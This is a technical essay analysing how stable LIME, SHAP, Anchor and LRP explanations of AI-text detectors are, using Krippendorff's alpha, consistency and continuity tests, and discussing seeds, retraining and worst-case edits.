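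The demand is harder to justify for continuity. Suppose a detector gives a document a 0.90 probability of being machine-generated and the fully masked document 0.50. The SHAP scores must then add up to 0.40, and might be 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. A small edit lowers the document's probability to 0.70, which leaves the label unchanged but halves the total to 0.20. If every score halves, alpha is again 0.30, even though the explainer has correctly reflected the detector's lower confidence.

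Interval alpha is also unsuitable for comparing different explainers, because their scores have different meanings. LIME's scores are the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP's are shares of a total. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 24 of whom considered the raw scores of different explainers not directly comparable.

Because interval alpha squares the differences, it depends mostly on the words with large scores. This is why the table gives 0.93 for two runs that agree on the top word but rank the other three in opposite orders. Noise among unimportant words can sharply lower a rank correlation, but it hardly affects alpha as long as a few words clearly stand out. If no words stand out, $D_e$ is small and the same noise gives a low alpha. A detector that relies on many weak cues spread over the whole text therefore tends to make its explainers look less stable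 than a detector that relies on a few telltale words.

Interval alpha can also be read as a share of variance. The article on *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistical software R, connects it with a standard statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a fixed average, an effect of the word and random noise. An alpha of 0.7 means that about 70% of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between words and the rest from noise between runs. Alpha can also handle any number of runs at once, whereas a correlation coefficient for five runs would have to be averaged over ten pairs.

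### Rules, zeros and variants of alpha

Schoenegger and colleagues converted each of Anchor's rules into a vector of zeros and ones. A word gets a 1 if it is in the rule and a 0 otherwise. The two runs above that each select 10 of 100 words and share 5 can serve as an example, if one thinks of them as two long rules. They disagree on 10 words out of 100, so $D_o$ is 0.10. The pool contains 20 ones and 180 zeros, and two random draws from it differ with a probability of

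$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 20 \times 180}{200 \times 199} = 0.181.$$

Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. It is much lower than the raw agreement of 90% because most of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

Alpha also depends on document length. If the runs select 10 words out of 50 and again share 5, the Jaccard index is still 0.33, but alpha falls to 0.38, because sharing 5 words by chance is more likely when there are fewer to choose from.

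Real rules can be much shorter. If each run returns a one-word rule, alpha is 1 when the words match and almost exactly 0 when they do not. A mismatch is not necessarily an error. Schoenegger and colleagues note that a document can have several valid rules, and Anchor may have found a different one.

The conversion also discards the relative importance of words, which LIME and SHAP scores preserve. Suppose two LIME runs select 10 words each and share 5, as before. If the shared words have a score of 3 in both runs and the others a score of 1, interval alpha is 0.89. If the shared words have a score of 1 and the others a score of 3, it is 0.03. Anchor would get 0.45 in both cases. Ranking Anchor against LIME and SHAP by alpha therefore requires care.

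In these calculations, a word that LIME leaves out counts as a zero. This is better than treating the word as missing, which alpha also allows. With missing values, alpha would use only the 5 words that both runs scored, and would not reflect the runs' disagreement about which other words belong in the explanation.

Besides the interval version, there are several other versions of alpha, which differ in how they measure the distance between two values. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines four that could apply to word scores:

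| Version | Squared difference between values $c$ and $k$ | Alpha for (4, 3, 2, 1) and (8, 6, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 if they are equal, 1 otherwise | −0.08 |
| Ordinal | squared distance between their ranks in the pool | 0.43 |
| Interval | $(c-k)^2$ | 0.30 |
| Ratio | $\left(\frac{c-k}{c+k}\right)^2$ | 0.34 |

Nominal alpha makes little sense for decimal scores because it treats 0.21 and 0.22 as a complete mismatch. Ratio alpha assumes a scale that starts at zero, and for the scores 0.04 and −0.04 it would divide by zero. This leaves the ordinal and interval versions. Ordinal alpha is below 1 in this example, even though both runs rank the words in the same order, because it ranks all eight scores together and the doubled scores of one run end up higher than those of the other. Removing the effect of scale would require ranking the words within each run first.

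In Krippendorff's example, four coders rate twelve units on a scale from 1 to 5, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 when the ratings are treated as nominal data, 0.815 as ordinal, 0.849 as interval and 0.797 as ratio.

Schoenegger and colleagues do not state which version they used. The choice does not affect alpha for Anchor, because its values are all zeros and ones. Any two unequal values therefore differ by the same amount, which cancels out of $D_o/D_e$. The choice could matter a good deal for SHAP and LIME, so their alpha values can be compared with those of another paper only after checking that both used the same version.

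### The customary thresholds

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. The minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences.

These thresholds were made for human coders, and there is no strong reason to think they suit explanations. Two runs that rank every word identically can get 0.30, which would count as worthless, and two runs that reverse three words out of four can get 0.93, which would count as reliable. The remedies for disagreement also differ. Researchers can rewrite the instructions for human coders or drop an ambiguous category, whereas with LIME they can increase the number of masked copies, which reduces the noise but takes more computation.

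Schoenegger and colleagues call the consistency of LIME and Anchor "far below what could be considered reliable". They do not apply a fixed threshold, but both averages are under 0.2, so this judgment doesn't depend on the exact threshold chosen.

### How much the choice of measure matters

Much of the research compares different explainers. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied LIME, two gradient-based explainers and two approximations of SHAP to classifiers of film reviews and of pairs of sentences. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$ over all the words. Among pairs of explainers that don't share an algorithm, $\tau$ averaged 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, and only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small relative of the RoBERTa models used as text detectors.

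Part of this disagreement may come from the measure. In a follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely and colleagues colour the words of a sentence from a film review by each explainer's scores. The pictures look alike, and almost all the explainers highlight the word "technically", but the average $\tau$ is 0.01. One would expect this if the explainers agreed on the few words that matter and ordered the rest differently. But that probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Neely and colleagues also report similar results with Pearson's correlation. Large scores dominate Pearson's correlation, so it should have been clearly higher if the explainers had disagreed only about unimportant words.

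Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation between explainers to measure their quality. Judging an explainer by its agreement with others assumes there is one ideal ranking of the words, but several rankings may be equally faithful to the model. This argument has less force against consistency tests. LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be right because they define importance differently. Two runs of LIME on the same document estimate the same quantities, so if they differ, at least one contains an error.

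Krishna and colleagues used six measures to compare explainers on a classifier of news texts. For the measures that need a cutoff, they used the top 11 words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers, but feature agreement reached 0.61 for one pair of gradient-based explainers, and LIME's rank correlation with the other explainers was between 0.4 and 0.6. A reader who saw only the rank agreement would think that the explainers had almost nothing in common. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, since the sampling-based explainers ran until their scores settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommends.

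Measures of agreement can have different scales. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, compares the explainer DeepLIFT with scores taken from a model's attention weights. Their pairwise rank agreement, the share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order, is 0.75, and their Spearman correlation is 0.64. Random rankings would average 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so the higher number doesn't show stronger agreement. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$ is twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5.

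The most direct evidence about stability comes from *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which extends a 2024 paper by Burger, Walter and Le. The 2025 study attacked LIME explanations of a DistilBERT classifier by replacing words with near-synonyms. At each step, the search chose the replacement that most reduced the similarity between the old and new explanations without changing the classifier's label. An attack succeeded if the similarity fell below a threshold.

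In one example, a patient describes heartburn, and the attack changes "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remains the top word in the explanation by a wide margin. The similarity between the two explanations ranges from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

Burger and colleagues ran the attack on 50 texts for each combination of measure and threshold. These are the success rates on descriptions of medical symptoms, which average 29 words, with a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the rates after a correction for synonyms:

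| Measure | Standard version | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$ | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. LIME appears very unstable when measured by the Jaccard index but quite robust when measured by RBO with $p = 0.9$.

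The figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a similarity of 0.5 means something different on each scale. Two lists of equal length have a Jaccard index of 0.5 when they share two thirds of their words, which many people would call fairly similar. The "Kendall" results also need a caveat, because the formula that Burger and colleagues give counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, not discordant pairs. If the last of ten words moves to the top, every position changes and the similarity is 0, while the real Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.6. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-perfect success rate to LIME's randomness, which is enough to lower the similarity on such a sensitive measure even when the edits have little effect.

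The correction for synonyms gives partial credit when a replacement takes the original word's place in the explanation. If "vomit" becomes "puked", the standard Jaccard index treats them as unrelated words, although the explanation still points to the same symptom. Burger and colleagues measured how close two words are with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Embeddings can overstate similarity, and Burger and colleagues note that even "good" and "frog" would probably get some credit. The footrule's fall from 92% to 0% may therefore be partly due to the correction giving too much credit.

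Text detectors depend on wording, so counting synonyms as agreement between explanations would be a mistake. Schoenegger and colleagues avoid the question in their continuity test by comparing scores only for words that the edit left unchanged.

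## Consistency: explaining the same document again

To test consistency, Schoenegger and colleagues explained each document five times with every pairing of detector and explainer, using a different random seed each time. These are the resulting values of Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where random scores got −0.167:

| Explainer | Guo | Solaiman | DetectGPT | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
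| SHAP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.695 |
| Anchor | 0.316 | 0.135 | 0.097 | 0.160 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.136 |

SHAP is perfectly consistent on the two RoBERTa detectors. The other seven consistency values are all below 0.32, less than half the minimum social scientists require for even tentative conclusions.

To picture LIME's alpha values of about 0.19 on the RoBERTa detectors, suppose two runs each pick ten words from a 100-word document, and alpha depends only on which words they pick. Alpha is then 0.12 if the lists share two words and 0.23 if they share three. Two random lists would share one word on average. LIME's real alpha also depends on the sizes of the scores, but a professor who ran LIME twice on the same essay could easily get two lists that mostly disagree.

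SHAP is perfectly consistent for two detectors and close to chance for the third, so its average of 0.695, which looks like moderate consistency, does not describe any of the three cases. Schoenegger and colleagues included DetectGPT in the average to match their other experiments, and note that the ranking of the explainers is the same without it. This is true of the averages, but the ranking differs between detectors. LIME beats Anchor on the Solaiman detector, and Anchor is slightly ahead of SHAP on DetectGPT, although a gap of 0.013 probably means little.

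The master's thesis reports averages of 1.000 for SHAP and 0.192 for LIME over the two RoBERTa detectors alone. It has no stability results for Anchor because Schoenegger estimated that computing them would take at least another 900 hours.

Anchor's published average is 0.160, but its three values average 0.183. The published average would match if the value for the Solaiman detector were 0.067. The appendix gives 0.135 for Anchor on that detector in both the consistency and continuity tests, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Anchor's consistency is poor in either case.

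### Where the variation comes from

LIME generates new masked copies of the document in every run. A word's score is roughly the difference between the detector's average output on the copies that contain the word and on those that don't. With 1,000 copies, each average is taken over about 500 of them.

This is a small number for a long document. In one example from the thesis, a detector gives a text of about 145 words a 0.9992 probability of being machine-generated, and the fully masked text 0.0005. The words' total effect is almost 1, or about 0.007 per word. Suppose the detector's outputs on the masked copies typically differ from the predictions of LIME's linear model by 0.3 (an invented figure). The standard error of one word's score is then about 0.019, nearly three times the average score. A few very influential words would still make the list in every run, but chance would largely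 determine which other words fill the remaining places.

Anchor estimates the precision of each candidate rule from at most 200 rewrites. For a precision near 0.75, the standard error is about 0.03. If two candidates have true precisions of 0.75 and 0.78, the worse one will look better about one time in four. The search then extends the candidates that look best, so an early mistake affects every later round. Schoenegger did not expect consistent rules from a search this short.

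Anchor did best on the Guo detector, perhaps because a few words determine many of that detector's verdicts. Schoenegger and colleagues counted how often Anchor produced the same rule for two different documents. Randomly chosen pairs averaged 0.42 matching rules with the Guo detector, compared with 0.09 for the Solaiman detector and 0.06 for DetectGPT. Words that recur in the rules for different documents should also recur in repeated runs on one document.

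SHAP's Partition Explainer uses a fixed tree, so it sends the detector the same masked copies in every run. If the detector is deterministic, alpha has to be 1.000. The result applies only to this version of SHAP, since versions that sample masked copies at random can vary between runs.

An explainer can also make the same error in every run. Suppose the phrase "it is important" raises a detector's output by 0.40, but only if all three words are present. The words contribute equally, so their Shapley values are 0.133 each. The Partition Explainer first splits the phrase into two groups, and the result depends on where it splits:

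| Method | it | is | important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Tree that groups "it is" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tree that groups "is important" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Either tree would get a perfect alpha, even though both give one word twice the score of the others for reasons unrelated to the detector.

### Noise from the detector

SHAP also sends DetectGPT the same masked copies of the document in every run, so the fall in SHAP's consistency from 1.000 to 0.084 comes entirely from the detector's random rewrites.

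The worked example of SHAP, in which "In conclusion" gets a credit of 0.27, shows how the noise affects the scores. The credit is the average of two differences, 0.74 − 0.50 and 0.91 − 0.61. If each of these four outputs has an independent random error of about 0.05, the credit will also have an error of about 0.05. The scores of single words have somewhat smaller errors, because SHAP averages over more outputs to compute them. But most of these scores are also much smaller than 0.27, so the noise can easily change the order of the words.

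Masking probably makes the noise worse. DetectGPT uses a language model for its rewrites, and this model often fails on short or incoherent text. After three failed attempts, the implementation in the study replaces words with random tokens. An explainer's masked copies are the kind of text likely to trigger this fallback.

For LIME and Anchor, the DetectGPT results combine noise from the explainer with noise from the detector. LIME also used half as many masked copies for DetectGPT as for the other detectors. The published values don't show how much of the noise comes from each source. A researcher could separate the two sources by making DetectGPT reuse the same rewrites whenever it receives the same text, while LIME and Anchor continue to draw new samples. Any remaining variation would then come from the explainer.

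It is debatable whether the DetectGPT column measures consistency, since the detector's prediction can change from run to run. Even a perfect explainer would have to give different explanations if the detector's outputs had changed. An unstable explanation would then usefully warn the professor that the verdict depends partly on chance.

### What more computation would buy

LIME did poorly partly because it had only a fifth of its default number of masked copies on the RoBERTa detectors. LIME and SHAP were given about the same time, which is a fair comparison for anyone who has 30 seconds to explain a verdict, and SHAP was much more consistent. But the comparison doesn't show how consistent LIME can be with more time. Schoenegger writes in the thesis that the consistency test can only establish a lower bound, because language-model detectors are so slow that the explainers have to be stopped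 before they converge. Schoenegger recommends more samples for LIME but doesn't measure how much they help.

One can estimate the benefit by treating alpha as a share of variance. LIME's alpha of 0.179 on the Guo detector then means that the noise has 0.821/0.179, or 4.6, times as much variance as the real differences between words. Averaging the scores of $k$ independent runs divides the variance of the noise by $k$. If one run has an alpha of $\alpha$, the expected alpha between averages of $k$ runs is

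$$\alpha_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha},$$

which statisticians know as the Spearman–Brown formula. The table shows how many runs one would have to average to reach the two customary thresholds:

| Pairing | Alpha of single runs | Runs needed for 0.667 | Runs needed for 0.800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Solaiman | 0.204 | 8 | 16 |
| LIME, Guo | 0.179 | 10 | 19 |
| SHAP, DetectGPT | 0.084 | 22 | 44 |

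Five times as many masked copies should help LIME about as much as averaging five runs. With the default of 5,000 copies, its alpha would therefore be about 0.52 on the Guo detector and 0.56 on the Solaiman detector, a large improvement but still below 0.667. To reach 0.8, LIME would need roughly 16,000 to 18,000 copies, and an explanation would take eight or nine minutes instead of 30 seconds. That would be too slow for a website that checks thousands of essays, but acceptable for a hearing about a single essay.

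These estimates are rough because they assume that Schoenegger and colleagues used interval alpha and that one value represents all the documents, though some must be easier to explain consistently than others. LIME's limit of ten words causes another problem. The average of 19 runs will usually contain many more than ten words, and if a developer cuts the list back to ten, words with nearly equal scores can still swap places at the cutoff. More masked copies make the scores more precise, but they can't separate the tenth word from the eleventh if both matter equally.

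A developer who doesn't know how many copies are enough can keep adding them until the scores settle, as Krishna and colleagues did with some of the explainers they compared. The number of copies then varies with the document, since a text with a few decisive words will need fewer than one whose evidence is spread across many words.

For SHAP on DetectGPT, reducing the detector's noise is more efficient than averaging many explanations. Using DetectGPT's usual 100 rewrites instead of five would cut the variance of the noise to a twentieth and raise SHAP's alpha to about 0.65. Averaging 20 SHAP runs with five rewrites would have the same effect but take more than two hours, compared with about 50 minutes for one run with 100 rewrites. The extra rewrites would probably not improve the verdicts, since in the study DetectGPT labelled 70.5% of the documents correctly with 100 rewrites and 74.4%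 with five.

### Explanations from retrained classifiers

All five runs in the consistency test explained the same copy of each detector. But developers retrain their models, and a new random seed produces a slightly different detector even with the same data. The seed determines the order of the training texts, the starting values of the output layer, and which parts of the network the training procedure switches off at each step.

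A group at the Catholic University of Louvain has used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to study how this affects explanations. LRP explains a classifier's output by tracing it back through the network and dividing it among the input words. LRP is deterministic, so if two copies of a classifier get different explanations for the same document, the difference comes from their training.

The work grew out of a project on detecting machine-generated news. Bogaert (2025) recounts in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* that ChatGPT's release made the project's ideas about detection obsolete. Around the same time, Bogaert reran experiments on French press articles with new seeds and noticed that the accuracy hardly changed but the most relevant words did.

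To study this, Bogaert trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, to distinguish news from opinion pieces. The copies used the same 8,000 training articles and differed only in their seeds. Bogaert then selected the 100 copies with the most similar accuracies (95.0% to 95.7%) and explained their classifications of two texts of about 50 tokens each. Every copy labelled both texts as news, but the correlation between explanations from different copies was only 0.126 for one text and 0.380 for the other.

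Some of the differences were easy to see. Two copies put most of the weight on punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third emphasised political nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader who saw only one of these explanations would form a definite idea of how the classifier works, but would have formed a different one if the seed had been different.

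Pearson's correlation and interval alpha are nearly equal if the scores from all copies have about the same average and spread. By this rough comparison, retraining changed the explanation of the first text more than a new LIME run typically did for the RoBERTa detectors.

The group's later studies use a measure from *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025). It correlates each copy's explanation with the average explanation of all the other copies, then averages these correlations. It is higher than the typical correlation between two copies because the average explanation contains less noise than any single one. With 100 copies, it is close to the square root of the pairwise correlation, so a value of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between two copies, and 0.5 to about 0.25.

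Retraining changes explanations little when one word decides the label. Loncour (2025), in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, trained 100 copies of RoBERTa on sentences that contained either "John" or "James" and were otherwise identical. In sentences of ten words, agreement between the copies' explanations was close to 1, and every copy gave the name the highest score in all 100 test sentences. Agreement was slightly lower in sentences of 50 words, because longer sentences contain more irrelevant words, whose small scores varied from copy to copy.

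The explanations became much less stable when the label depended on a missing word. In another of Loncour's experiments, one class of sentences contained "John" and the other had no name. The copies still classified the sentences almost perfectly, but for the class without a name, agreement between their explanations averaged about 0.6 and fell as low as 0.45. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, replaced the name with a random word and found agreement of around 0.7. Random explanations would score about 0.

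LRP, SHAP and LIME can only score words that are in the text. If a text gets its label because "John" is absent, these methods have to assign the scores to words that had little to do with the label. Text detectors may have this problem with human-written documents. A detector might label an essay "human-written" mainly because it lacks a chatbot's stock phrases, and scores for the words in the essay can't show that.

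On real texts, stability depends heavily on the task. Loncour and colleagues trained one set of classifiers to tell astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and another to tell French news from opinion. The explanations were more stable for the abstracts, and accuracy was higher (99.8%, compared with about 96% for the press articles). The researchers suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, but acknowledge that differences in language and text length could also explain the result.

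A classifier's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how stable its explanations are. Loncour found similar agreement for shortened press articles and French film reviews, around 0.5 for the reviews, although the classifiers were right on 90.9% of the articles and 87.5% of the reviews. Text detection is probably closer to these tasks than to sorting scientific abstracts. People and chatbots use many of the same words when they answer the same question, so a detector has to rely more on how the words are put together.

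Explanations can differ even when the verdicts are nearly unanimous. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) trained 100 copies of CamemBERT and tested them on ten French news and opinion excerpts. All the copies agreed on the label of eight excerpts, 96 agreed on the ninth, and they split 43 to 57 on the tenth. Among copies that gave the correct label, agreement between explanations was 0.6 to 0.8 for news but only 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion.

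Agreement was much lower on the single most important word. It rose as Bogaert and colleagues included more of the top words, and levelled off at about 20 words for opinion and 60 for news. A short list, which is what most users look at, is therefore less stable than the full set of scores. The human annotators, who highlighted the words that led them to their own labels, agreed more than the models did on the most important words.

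These results don't necessarily count against LRP, because each explanation may correctly describe its own copy of the classifier. They matter to the professor if the company behind her detector retrains it between the accusation and the hearing. The verdict on the essay could stay the same while a different word moves to the top of the list. A deterministic explainer can't prevent this, since SHAP's perfect alpha applies only to repeated explanations of one fixed copy.

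## Continuity: explaining a slightly edited document

To test continuity, Schoenegger and colleagues edited each document instead of explaining the same text again. They picked one token at random and had T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, replace it with different text, which could be longer than the original token. They made five edited versions of each document, checked that the detector gave each version the same label as the original, and computed alpha across the explanations, using only the words that all the versions share.

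For example, T5 might turn "In conclusion, sleep is important for health" into "In conclusion, regular exercise is important for health". Only the scores of the six words that the edit left unchanged count. If the score of "conclusion" drops from +0.21 to +0.05, alpha falls.

Random replacement words would have been simpler, but they might make texts look human-written to a detector. For example, suppose DetectGPT is given a machine-generated text with a log probability of −200 whose rewrites average −206, so the gap $d$ is 6. Replacing a word with a random one lowers the text's log probability to −210. If one rewrite in five replaces the random word with something sensible, the other four still score 10 lower, and the rewrites average −214. The gap falls to 4, and with a threshold of 5 the label changes to "human-written". With random words, the label check could therefore remove many machine-generated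 texts and leave mostly human ones.

T5's replacements fit their context better, but T5 sometimes failed to produce five different ones. Schoenegger and colleagues then used random tokens instead, so the test includes some disruptive edits.

### How much one edit changes the scores

These are the alpha values, with the average consistency in the last column. Random scores got about −0.14 in this test.

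| Explainer | Guo | Solaiman | DetectGPT | Average continuity | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.896 | 0.812 | 0.081 | 0.596 | 0.695 |
| LIME | 0.478 | 0.439 | 0.265 | 0.394 | 0.136 |
| Anchor | 0.367 | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.160 |

SHAP's explanations for the two RoBERTa detectors change little when a document is slightly edited. Both values are above 0.8, the customary minimum for reliable data, while none of the other seven values reaches 0.5.

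SHAP is deterministic on these two detectors, so the edits account for all of its disagreement. If alpha is a share of variance, the typical shift in a word's score after an edit (one standard deviation) is about a third of the usual spread between words for the Guo detector and about half for the Solaiman detector. That is a noticeable effect for an edit to one token in a text of 50 to 150 words. A word with clearly the highest score will usually stay first, but words in the middle of the ranking can easily trade places.

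Some of this change may come from SHAP's tree of word groups rather than from the detector. A fixed rule builds the tree from the text's tokens, so an edit that adds a token can change where the tree splits a nearby phrase. In the earlier example, "it is important", the three words scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 with one tree, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 with another. Alpha between these two explanations is −0.25, although the detector treats the phrase identically in both cases. A three-word example is extreme, and most of a long document's tree probably stays the same after a small edit, but the published values don't separate this effect from real changes in the detector's behaviour.

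The Solaiman detector was trained on GPT-2's writing and is presumably less confident on ChatGPT's, which may explain its lower alpha. When a detector is less confident, a small edit can move its probability further and rescale all of SHAP's scores. The Guo detector also seems to rely on a few telltale words, which makes a high alpha easier to reach.

Anchor's three values average 0.210, which matches the published average. So if one of its two identical figures for the Solaiman detector is a copying error, it is probably the one in the consistency test.

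### Why LIME agreed better on edited documents

LIME scored higher on edited documents than on identical ones with all three detectors. On DetectGPT its alpha rose from 0.023 to 0.265. Anchor also gained slightly on two detectors. This makes no sense if the two tests differ only in the edit, because an edit should only add to the differences between explanations.

In the thesis, Schoenegger suggests that the handling of random seeds may partly explain LIME's higher score. In the consistency test, every run had its own random seed. In the continuity test, the program reset the random number generator to the same state before each explanation, so that others could reproduce the results.

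LIME uses the random numbers to select which words to mask in each copy. If two documents have the same number of words, the same seed masks the same positions in each pair of corresponding copies. The masks determine LIME's sampling error. For example, the copies that keep "health" may by chance include unusually many on which the detector is confident, and LIME then scores "health" too high. With the same masks, it scores "health" too high in the edited document as well, so the two explanations agree partly because they share the same error.

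The tests therefore differ in two respects, the document and the seed. Here are the values for the Guo detector, arranged by both:

| | Same document | Edited document |
|---|---|---|
| New seed for every explanation | SHAP 1.000, LIME 0.179 | SHAP 0.896, LIME unknown |
| Same seed for every explanation | SHAP 1.000, LIME 1.000 | SHAP 0.896, LIME 0.478 |

The seed makes no difference to SHAP. LIME's 1.000 follows from how LIME works rather than from measurement, because with the same document, the same masks and a deterministic detector, it must return the same explanation. LIME's 0.478 should therefore be compared with 1.000, not 0.179. This resolves the puzzle, since editing one token reduced LIME's agreement by more than half and SHAP's by about a tenth.

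One can estimate the missing value by splitting the variation in the scores into real differences between words and noise. Let $\alpha$ be an explainer's consistency with new seeds, $c$ the share of the real differences that survives an edit, and $\rho$ the share of the noise that repeats from one explanation to the next. The expected continuity is then roughly

$$\alpha_{\text{edit}} = c\,\alpha + \rho\,(1-\alpha).$$

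For SHAP on the RoBERTa detectors, $\alpha$ is 1, so $c$ equals the continuity values, 0.896 and 0.812. If LIME's real differences survive an edit as well as SHAP's do and none of its noise repeats, its continuity should be about 0.16 on the Guo detector and 0.17 on the Solaiman detector, slightly below its consistency. To reach the published 0.478 and 0.439, between 34% and 39% of its noise would have to repeat. That seems plausible because, if T5 replaced one word with two, LIME would draw different masks despite the same seed, so only some of the versions would share their errors.

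The estimate assumes that Schoenegger and colleagues used the interval version of alpha and that edits change LIME's word effects about as much as SHAP's. Running LIME on the edited documents with new seeds would be an easy way to check the estimate.

On DetectGPT, SHAP got 0.081 on edited documents and 0.084 on identical ones. The edit added nothing noticeable to the noise from the detector's random rewrites, but it may still have affected the explanations. If $c$ were 0.85, its average for the other two detectors, the same formula would give SHAP an expected continuity of 0.071, only 0.013 below the value for an edit that changes nothing. The noise makes this gap so small that SHAP's continuity on DetectGPT is in practice a second measurement of the detector's noise.

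On DetectGPT alone, LIME has the best continuity of the three explainers and SHAP the worst. A developer who looked only at these values would choose LIME, although its explanations of identical documents agreed with each other less than SHAP's did. Repeated masks raise LIME's score, but SHAP has no random masks to repeat. The reset apparently did not make DetectGPT repeat its own rewrites, because that would have raised SHAP's score too.

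Schoenegger's thesis introduces continuity as a form of stability that depends less than consistency on whether the explainer has had time to converge, but LIME's results don't support this. If LIME used a new seed for each explanation, sampling noise would limit its continuity to about the level of its consistency. Reusing the seed doesn't remove the noise, but part of it cancels out when the explanations are compared.

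A continuity score should therefore come with a consistency score obtained under the same seed policy. To judge an explainer, it is better to use new seeds in both tests and divide continuity by consistency, which estimates $c$. Psychologists make a similar correction when they correlate two unreliable tests. The correction works poorly when consistency is close to zero, so LIME would first need many more masked copies.

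Results from a repeated seed still help predict what users will see. If a company fixes the seed in its product and a student changes one word of an essay, the professor will get two LIME explanations with an agreement of about 0.478. She may take this agreement as a sign that the highlighted words matter, even though much of it would disappear if the explanations used different seeds.

### What an unchanged label leaves open

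The label check doesn't guarantee that the detector treats the edited document like the original. If the detector relies on different words to reach the same label, an explainer that reports the change scores worse on the test.

The detector's score would be a useful second filter. With a threshold of 0.5, an edit can lower a probability from 0.98 to 0.55 without changing the label, and no accurate explainer would return the same word scores for both texts. An earlier example used the SHAP scores 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, which explain a rise from 0.50 for the fully masked document to 0.90 for the complete one. If an edit lowers the probability and all four scores shrink in proportion, interval alpha changes as follows:

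| Probability after the edit | Sum of the scores | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The penalty is small at first and then grows quickly. In this example, a filter that kept the probability within 0.04 of the original would almost remove the penalty. However, it would discard more edits of documents about which the detector is uncertain, leaving the easy ones. An alternative is to keep all the edits and report alpha separately for small and large changes in probability.

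With DetectGPT, even the label check depends partly on chance for documents near the threshold. A filter on DetectGPT's score would have the same problem unless it averaged the score over many rewrites.

A score filter would still miss cases like the earlier pair of "In conclusion" and "In short", so recording how important the replaced word was would also help. Replacing an unimportant word should barely change the other scores, so a large change after such an edit counts against the explainer. If the edit removes the most important word and the verdict stays the same, the verdict must now depend more on other words, and their scores should rise.

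High continuity would also be worthless in an explainer that returned the same scores whatever the detector did. The thesis contains a useful comparison for this. To test contrastivity, Schoenegger cut tokens from the end of each document and had a language model write a new ending, until the detector changed its label. Schoenegger then computed alpha for the opening that both texts share. Combining both directions of the label change gives these values:

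| | SHAP, Guo | SHAP, Solaiman | LIME, Guo | LIME, Solaiman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged | 0.896 | 0.812 | 0.478 | 0.439 |
| Label changed | 0.47 | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

SHAP's scores for the shared words changed much more when the label changed, so its high continuity doesn't come from being insensitive to the detector's output. The comparison is imperfect because the new endings could replace up to half of the document, far more than one token. Schoenegger expected LIME to score lower than SHAP, since LIME selects only ten words and should choose them from the new ending. The fall in LIME's score also fits the explanation based on seeds. A new ending usually changes the number of words, so LIME would draw different masks for the two texts even with the same seed.

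### The worst edit instead of a typical one

Random edits reveal little about the most damaging one. A document of 100 words with ten plausible replacements for each word has 1,000 single-word edits. Suppose 1% of them wreck the explanation. Five random edits have a 95% chance of missing all ten, and the average alpha will hardly change. A search through all 1,000 edits will find them.

A student who hands in a chatbot's essay may not be able to avoid the label "machine-generated", but could search for an edit that makes the explanation highlight only "of" and "the", so that the accusation looks absurd. Nobody has tuned an honest student's essay to mislead the explainer, so the average over random edits is more relevant in that case.

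Researchers have proposed several worst-case measures besides the Lipschitz estimate. Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the largest change in the explanation within a given distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|e(x') - e(x)\|.$$

This measure doesn't divide by the distance between the inputs, so it doesn't become extremely large when they are nearly identical. But its value depends on the choice of $r$ and on the scale of the scores, which makes it hard to compare LIME with SHAP.

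Relative stability, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal activations, or in its output. The output version suits text detectors because it does not penalize an explainer whose scores change only because the detector's confidence has changed. The measure is hard to apply to LIME, though, because most of LIME's scores are zero and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

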